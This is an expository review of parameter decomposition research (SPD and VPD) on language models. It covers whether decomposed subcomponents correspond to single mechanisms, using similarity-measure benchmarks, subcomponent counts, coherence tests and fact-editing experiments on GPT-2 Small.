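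In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner tested whether curvature would group subcomponents better. He expected it would, and committed in advance to Fisher cosine, which compares subcomponents by their output-side gradients. He compared this measure with nine alternatives, including full K-FAC, which also uses input-side activations, and co-activation, the tendency of causal importances to rise together.

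Mayner used 20 published decompositions of residual networks with one to three layers, 15 from Bushnaq and colleagues' SPD and five from VPD. He knew the correct groups from the networks' parameters and scored each grouping by the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. He also measured how often a pair from the same mechanism scored higher than a pair from different mechanisms, where chance is 0.5.

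A separate benchmark contained 27 decompositions in which he had planted the correct groups himself.

| Measure of similarity | Agreement, 20 residual networks | Correct ranking of pairs, same networks | Agreement, 27 planted decompositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-activation | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.00 |
| K-FAC | 0.25 | 0.942 | 0.31 |
| Fisher cosine | −0.01 | 0.422 | 0.36 |

Fisher cosine did no better than randomly shuffled groups on the residual networks. K-FAC ranked pairs well but grouped the pieces poorly, which can happen because false pairs far outnumber true ones. If 100 mechanisms have two pieces each, there are 100 true pairs and 19,800 false ones. At an accuracy of 0.942, more than 1,100 false pairs outrank a true pair on average, so a clustering algorithm will often join the wrong pieces.

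K-FAC's average also hides a large difference between VPD and SPD. Its agreement was 0.80 on the five VPD decompositions but only about 0.06 on the SPD ones. For VPD, Mayner had to leave out both output matrices of every network because they failed a quality check, so the 0.80 covers only input matrices, which are easier to split.

The residual networks strongly favor co-activation. In those with several layers, the correct groups consist of the pieces in different layers that serve the same input feature. The network needs these pieces only when that feature is active, so their importances rise and fall together. The residual networks also belong to the same family as the compressed computation model, which may not compute in superposition. An excellent score on these networks is therefore weak evidence that a method can group heavily overlapping mechanisms.

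The planted decompositions also do not show that curvature becomes the better measure where mechanisms overlap. Co-activation carried no usable signal in them, so Fisher cosine was being compared with a measure that had already failed. Mayner treats the result as specific to how he built the benchmark. In another constructed test, he varied how often mechanisms were active together and how similar their effects on the output were. When independent mechanisms had the same effect, co-activation scored 0.48 higher than Fisher cosine, because the output-side gradients could not distinguish them. Over the whole range, Fisher cosine scored 0.16 higher, but the uncertainty interval included zero.

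No one knows the correct groups for the 67-million-parameter language model that VPD decomposed, so Mayner measured how much the model's predictions changed when it could use only a limited number of groups. On 196 held-out texts, co-activation again did best. Full K-FAC and Fisher cosine both did worse than a control that ignored the direction of the gradients, so the directions that curvature adds didn't help here. Mayner had planned to prevent texts from the same document from appearing in both the tuning and test sets, but the training data didn't identify documents. He therefore changed the question and the procedure before looking at any test results.

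He also chose groups that should produce a particular word and removed them. For the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", removing the co-activation groups made "her" about 1.5 million times less likely, while removing the K-FAC groups made it about six times less likely. Using the co-activation groups alone restored almost all of the prediction, while using the K-FAC groups alone restored almost none. The K-FAC groups disturbed unrelated text less, but that may be because they had less effect overall.

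Groups score well on these tests when the model needs their pieces at the same time, which is close to what co-activation measures. The tests support using co-activation to summarise the model's behaviour with few groups, but they can't confirm that the groups are mechanisms. Co-activation also relies on VPD's estimates of causal importance, which a long adversarial search showed to be incomplete.

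Mayner's page is undated and shows no sign of peer review. He also says VPD stands for "variational" parameter decomposition, but Bushnaq and colleagues named it "adversarial". The mistake doesn't affect the scores, but it is a reason to wait for an independent replication.

Even a replication would settle only how to group subcomponents, because every measure in the comparison starts from subcomponents that SPD or VPD had already found. If one of those subcomponents contains two overlapping mechanisms, both end up in the same group, no matter which similarity measure is used.

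## What decomposed language models show

The best evidence on whether each subcomponent implements a single mechanism is indirect. It comes from the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed with VPD. If the model's mechanisms overlap heavily and VPD can separate them, some matrices should have more subcomponents than could fit without overlap. If VPD can't separate them, some subcomponents should perform several unrelated functions.

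### 9,972 subcomponents in 24 matrices

Each of the model's four layers has six weight matrices. Four are used for attention. The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens a position attends to, the value matrix selects the information to carry over, and the output matrix writes it to the residual stream. The other two matrices lead into and out of the layer's 3,072 neurons. Together, the 24 matrices contain about 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters. Nearly all the rest are in the table that turns tokens into vectors, which VPD did not decompose.

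VPD could use up to 38,912 subcomponents. At the end of training, 9,972 were "alive", meaning that their average causal importance was above one in a million. The last column of the table gives the maximum combined rank of a layer's six matrices, each of which can have a rank of up to 768.

| Layer | Alive subcomponents | Needed per token, on average | Maximum combined rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 44.6 | 4,608 |
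| Second | 848 | 18.9 | 4,608 |
| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 | 4,608 |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 | 4,608 |
| All | 9,972 | 205.0 | 18,432 |

At a typical position, the model needs 205 subcomponents, which is about 2% of those alive and between eight and nine per matrix. Each subcomponent takes at most 3,840 numbers to store, so all 205 take fewer than 800,000, less than 3% of the 28 million weights.

### How well the needed subcomponents predict

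Bushnaq and colleagues measured the prediction loss under several kinds of mask. They also reported the pretraining compute recovered, which is how far the original model had got through training when it had the same loss. Every row except the top one leaves out the remainders Δ.

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
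| All, with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each at a strength equal to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The two measures give very different impressions. A rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 means the model assigns the correct next token about a fifth less probability, on geometric average. But the original model had reached 2.94 after 11.8% of its training, because loss falls quickly at first and slowly later.

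The subcomponents that VPD marks as unneeded contribute something useful in total, even without an adversary choosing the masks. The loss is 2.71 when they are all intact. Random masks, which weaken them by half on average, raise it by 0.13, and removing them completely raises it by 0.23.

The researchers know of only one other method with a published figure for compute recovered. It replaced the activations of one layer of GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million directions and recovered 10%. VPD did about as well while replacing every layer, but on a far smaller model. The researchers warn that the comparison assumes both models were trained with similar efficiency.

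The researchers also compared VPD with transcoders on the same model, replacing all four layers of neurons at once. VPD increased the loss less than transcoders did when the two were matched on active pieces per matrix, active pieces per layer of neurons or active parameters. However, VPD trains directly on the model's output, while transcoders normally learn to imitate each layer. When both methods were given the same objectives, VPD no longer did better in every comparison, although its results depended less on which objective was used.

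### Whether any matrix has more pieces than its rank

The decomposition as a whole isn't overcomplete. It has 9,972 alive subcomponents, fewer than the model's 12,288 neurons and far fewer than the maximum combined rank of 18,432. No layer has more alive subcomponents than its maximum rank of 4,608.

A single matrix could still have more subcomponents than its rank, but no matrix in the second layer does. Bushnaq and colleagues count 15 alive subcomponents in that layer's query matrix, 48 in its key matrix, 226 in its value matrix and 97 in its attention output matrix. The remaining 462 are in the two MLP matrices. If VPD is right about the query matrix, this 768-by-768 matrix functions as a matrix of rank 15.

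The totals for the other layers are less conclusive. If attention in the first layer also used 386 subcomponents, the two matrices around the neurons would have 3,323 between them, and at least one would have more than twice as many subcomponents as its rank. But the layer's total could also come from about 618 subcomponents in each of its six matrices, and then none would be overcomplete.

It also matters which matrix is overcomplete. The matrix leading out of the neurons maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, so it could have 2,000 subcomponents with linearly independent read directions, and only their write directions would have to overlap. SPD has already solved a smaller version of this case, the pentagon's W. The matrix leading into the neurons reads from only 768 dimensions. If it had more than 768 subcomponents, some would have to respond to each other's inputs, so a high count there would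 be evidence that VPD can separate mechanisms even when their read directions overlap, which is the harder case.

A low count doesn't rule out computation in superposition. As with Hänni and Mendel's ANDs, VPD could recover every column of an input matrix and still miss the functions that arise when those columns combine at a neuron. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their analysis. They can trace how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a given input, but not yet the function that connects them. Their early results suggest that subcomponents interact at neurons in simpler ways than they might have. Bushnaq and colleagues speculate that this is because subcomponents that interacted heavily would be hard to remove separately.

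### Why extra capacity made no difference

To test for feature splitting, the researchers ran VPD with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the main decomposition's capacity (about 19,000 to 156,000 subcomponents). The number of subcomponents alive stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, and neither the number needed per token nor the accuracy changed much. With transcoders, nearly every added direction came into use as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 32,000, and a further check confirmed that the added directions were splitting existing features. The researchers report the same stability in every other model they have decomposed with SPD or VPD, including a smaller language model trained on simple stories.

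It is unclear how this count relates to the 9,972 in the main decomposition. The capacity test counted subcomponents that were active at least once per million tokens. A subcomponent with an average importance above one in a million must be active at least that often, so the test's definition should give the *higher* number. The test may have ignored very small importances, or counted only the eight matrices around the neurons, which transcoders replace. If it counted only those eight, at least one would be overcomplete, because their maximum combined rank is 6,144.

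Bushnaq and colleagues take the flat count to mean that VPD uses only as many subcomponents as the model's structure requires. This fits the toy models, where SPD split an identity matrix acting on 40 features in ten dimensions into ten pieces. But a method that couldn't separate overlapping mechanisms would also produce a flat count. Even at half capacity, almost two thirds of the available subcomponents went unused, so capacity didn't limit the count. If VPD merges two mechanisms because they read nearly the same direction, adding another 100,000 subcomponents won't separate them.

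The count does depend on another setting, the penalty on frequent use. Bushnaq and colleagues say that too small a penalty tends to produce fewer subcomponents, which are overly polysemantic. Varying this penalty would therefore be more informative than varying the capacity. If the count levelled off as the penalty rose, with no loss of accuracy, that would strengthen the case that VPD had found all the mechanisms. If the count kept rising, it would reflect the researchers' choice of penalty as much as the model.

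The penalty also does little to separate rare mechanisms, because it counts uses within one training batch. A batch had 64 texts of 512 tokens, or 32,768 positions, so a mechanism the model uses once in a million positions almost never appears twice in the same batch. A single use adds log₂(1 + 1) = 1 to the penalty whether the mechanism has its own subcomponent or shares one with another rare mechanism. Theorists most expect mechanisms to share weights in the case of memorised facts, many of which are probably this rare.

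Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether parameter decomposition separates real connections from interference in a network where the interference is known. They also say that no third party has audited the method.

### Active but not important

A subcomponent can respond strongly to an input without affecting the model's prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore distinguish its causal importance from its activation, which they define as

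activation = |U| (V · φ)

where φ is the list of activations entering the matrix, V is the subcomponent's read direction and |U| is the length of its write direction. Activation measures what happens at that one matrix, while importance depends on everything that happens afterwards.

The researchers say that superposition makes more subcomponents interact with an input than matter to the output. In the pentagon's Wᵀ, for instance, the subcomponents for the active feature's two neighbours are active but not important, because the bias cancels their output.

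Superposition isn't the only reason a subcomponent can respond to a word without being important there. One query subcomponent in the second layer responds to most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but it is important mainly when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, and usually not when "she" or "they" does. An attention score multiplies what the query reads at one position by what the key reads at an earlier one. If the query subcomponent reads 3 from "is" and a key subcomponent reads 2 from an earlier "it", their product is 6. Without such a word, the key subcomponent reads about 0, so the product is also about 0 and removing the query subcomponent changes very little.

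Here the subcomponent is active but unimportant because the computation is conditional, which can happen without any directions overlapping. So one can't estimate how much superposition a model contains by counting such subcomponents.

### How coherent the subcomponents are

The researchers used intruder detection to compare subcomponents with transcoder directions. A language model is given several texts on which a subcomponent is active and one on which it isn't, and tries to pick out the intruder. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The task should be easier when the other texts have more in common.

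VPD's scores were much better when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. They justified this cutoff by noting that it raised the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. With the cutoff, VPD scored about as well as transcoders trained to imitate individual layers and better than transcoders trained on the model's final output.

Many subcomponents have an obvious theme. In the second layer's attention, one value subcomponent responds to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and one key subcomponent responds to the word "it". Others span several of the units that researchers usually study, such as attention heads. A query subcomponent that the model needs on 96.7% of tokens makes several heads attend to recent tokens, and removing it sharply reduces that attention in every head that had it. This supports the argument that a mechanism can be a single direction in the weights even when it involves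 several heads.

In the third layer, six subcomponents of the matrix leading out of the neurons respond to the opening character of emoticons such as ":)". Bushnaq and colleagues changed the write direction of one of them so that the model would complete emoticons with "o", as in a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects. They compared it with LoRA, a standard technique, which they used to train small low-rank changes to the same matrix. With 947 training examples, LoRA balanced success and side effects better than the manual edit. With only ten, it did better than the manual edit on text near the emoticons but worse on other text. The researchers call their example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model had a few specialised subcomponents.

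It isn't clear why VPD finds six subcomponents for emoticons. Emoticons might need a mechanism of rank six, or VPD might have divided one function more finely than necessary. The capacity test can't distinguish between these explanations, because it shows only that the total number of subcomponents stops growing.

### One subcomponent for women and science

Some subcomponents have no single theme. One, in the matrix leading out of the first layer's neurons, is active on female names and other words associated with women, but also in various other contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones. Bushnaq and colleagues say it appears to be polysemantic. It is also one of the six subcomponents that are enough to predict "her" after "The princess lost". Another, in the third layer's attention, is active inside angle brackets and in what look like chat messages.

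A rank-one subcomponent can write along only one line, so female names and scientific text both move the residual stream along the same line. If the two uses belonged to mechanisms that one could remove separately, splitting the subcomponent would normally reduce the penalty on frequent use. VPD left it whole, which could have happened for several reasons:

- Training may simply have missed the split.
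- The two halves may overlap so much that each would respond to the other's inputs, in which case removing either would damage both uses.
- The model may really use one signal for both purposes, perhaps relying on other subcomponents to tell them apart.

Overlap between mechanisms would have made the decomposition fail only in the second case. One could investigate by fitting a separate read direction to each use and checking whether either half can be removed on its own.

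Intruder scores are averages, so they don't show how common such subcomponents are. A subcomponent could also have a clear theme and still combine several mechanisms. If one was used for hundreds of separate facts about sport, its texts would look coherent, and the language model would easily pick out an intruder about cooking.

### Two sentences in GPT-2 Small

Christensen and Smith applied SPD to stored facts before VPD existed, in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025). They started with a toy transformer that had to find an earlier occurrence of a marker and repeat the token that followed it. SPD recovered the expected two-step circuit, with one subcomponent for each query and key matrix. The value matrix in the second layer, which has to carry the identity of any of 128 tokens, got 11 subcomponents, of which about five were active at a time. Much as with the identity matrix,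 SPD described how the matrix transmits a token's identity instead of creating a separate subcomponent for each token.

Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 Small on two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so little data, a decomposition can produce the right answer through a new, simpler mechanism built from idle parts of the network, rather than the mechanism the network actually uses. To discourage this, they added losses computed with a random selection of layers replaced and the others left unchanged, so that an invented mechanism may be missing part of its circuit.

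The decomposition had 96 active subcomponents. In the first layer's neurons, two were specific to Kobe Bryant, one on the token "obe" and one on "Bryant", and one was specific to Tiger Woods, on "Woods". Suppressing their directions in the original model made the correct sport much less likely but had little effect on 100 other facts. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit affected only the link from athlete to sport.

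This suggests that SPD can find directions a language model uses to recall particular facts, but it is weaker evidence that these directions are separate mechanisms. With only two sentences, a subcomponent just has to distinguish Bryant from Woods. It could also help recall facts about hundreds of other basketball players, and the decomposition would not show this. A harder test would include many athletes who share a name or a sport, such as Michael Jordan and Michael Phelps.

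Besides the subcomponent, the edit also removed everything else the original matrix does between the subcomponent's read and write directions, including any contribution from mechanisms that overlap with them. The results on the 100 other facts provide some reassurance that this did little damage elsewhere, but the damage would most likely affect facts that share weights with the one about Bryant, and a general list may contain few of those.

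Christensen and Smith used neither adversarial masks nor a penalty on frequent use, and they describe their evaluation as qualitative and specific to the task. Their decomposition therefore can't show how many mechanisms GPT-2 Small has or how tightly it packs them.

VPD's four-layer model covers far more text but may not be a demanding test of packing either. Bushnaq and colleagues note that many of its roughly 10,000 subcomponents seem to handle closing brackets and other delimiters, and suggest that this may be one of the few tasks simple enough for such a small model to do well. According to Shi and colleagues, published parameter decompositions reach only about 100 million parameters. Larger models store many more facts, and nobody yet knows whether their matrices would have more subcomponents than their rank, or whether more of those subcomponents would serve several purposes.
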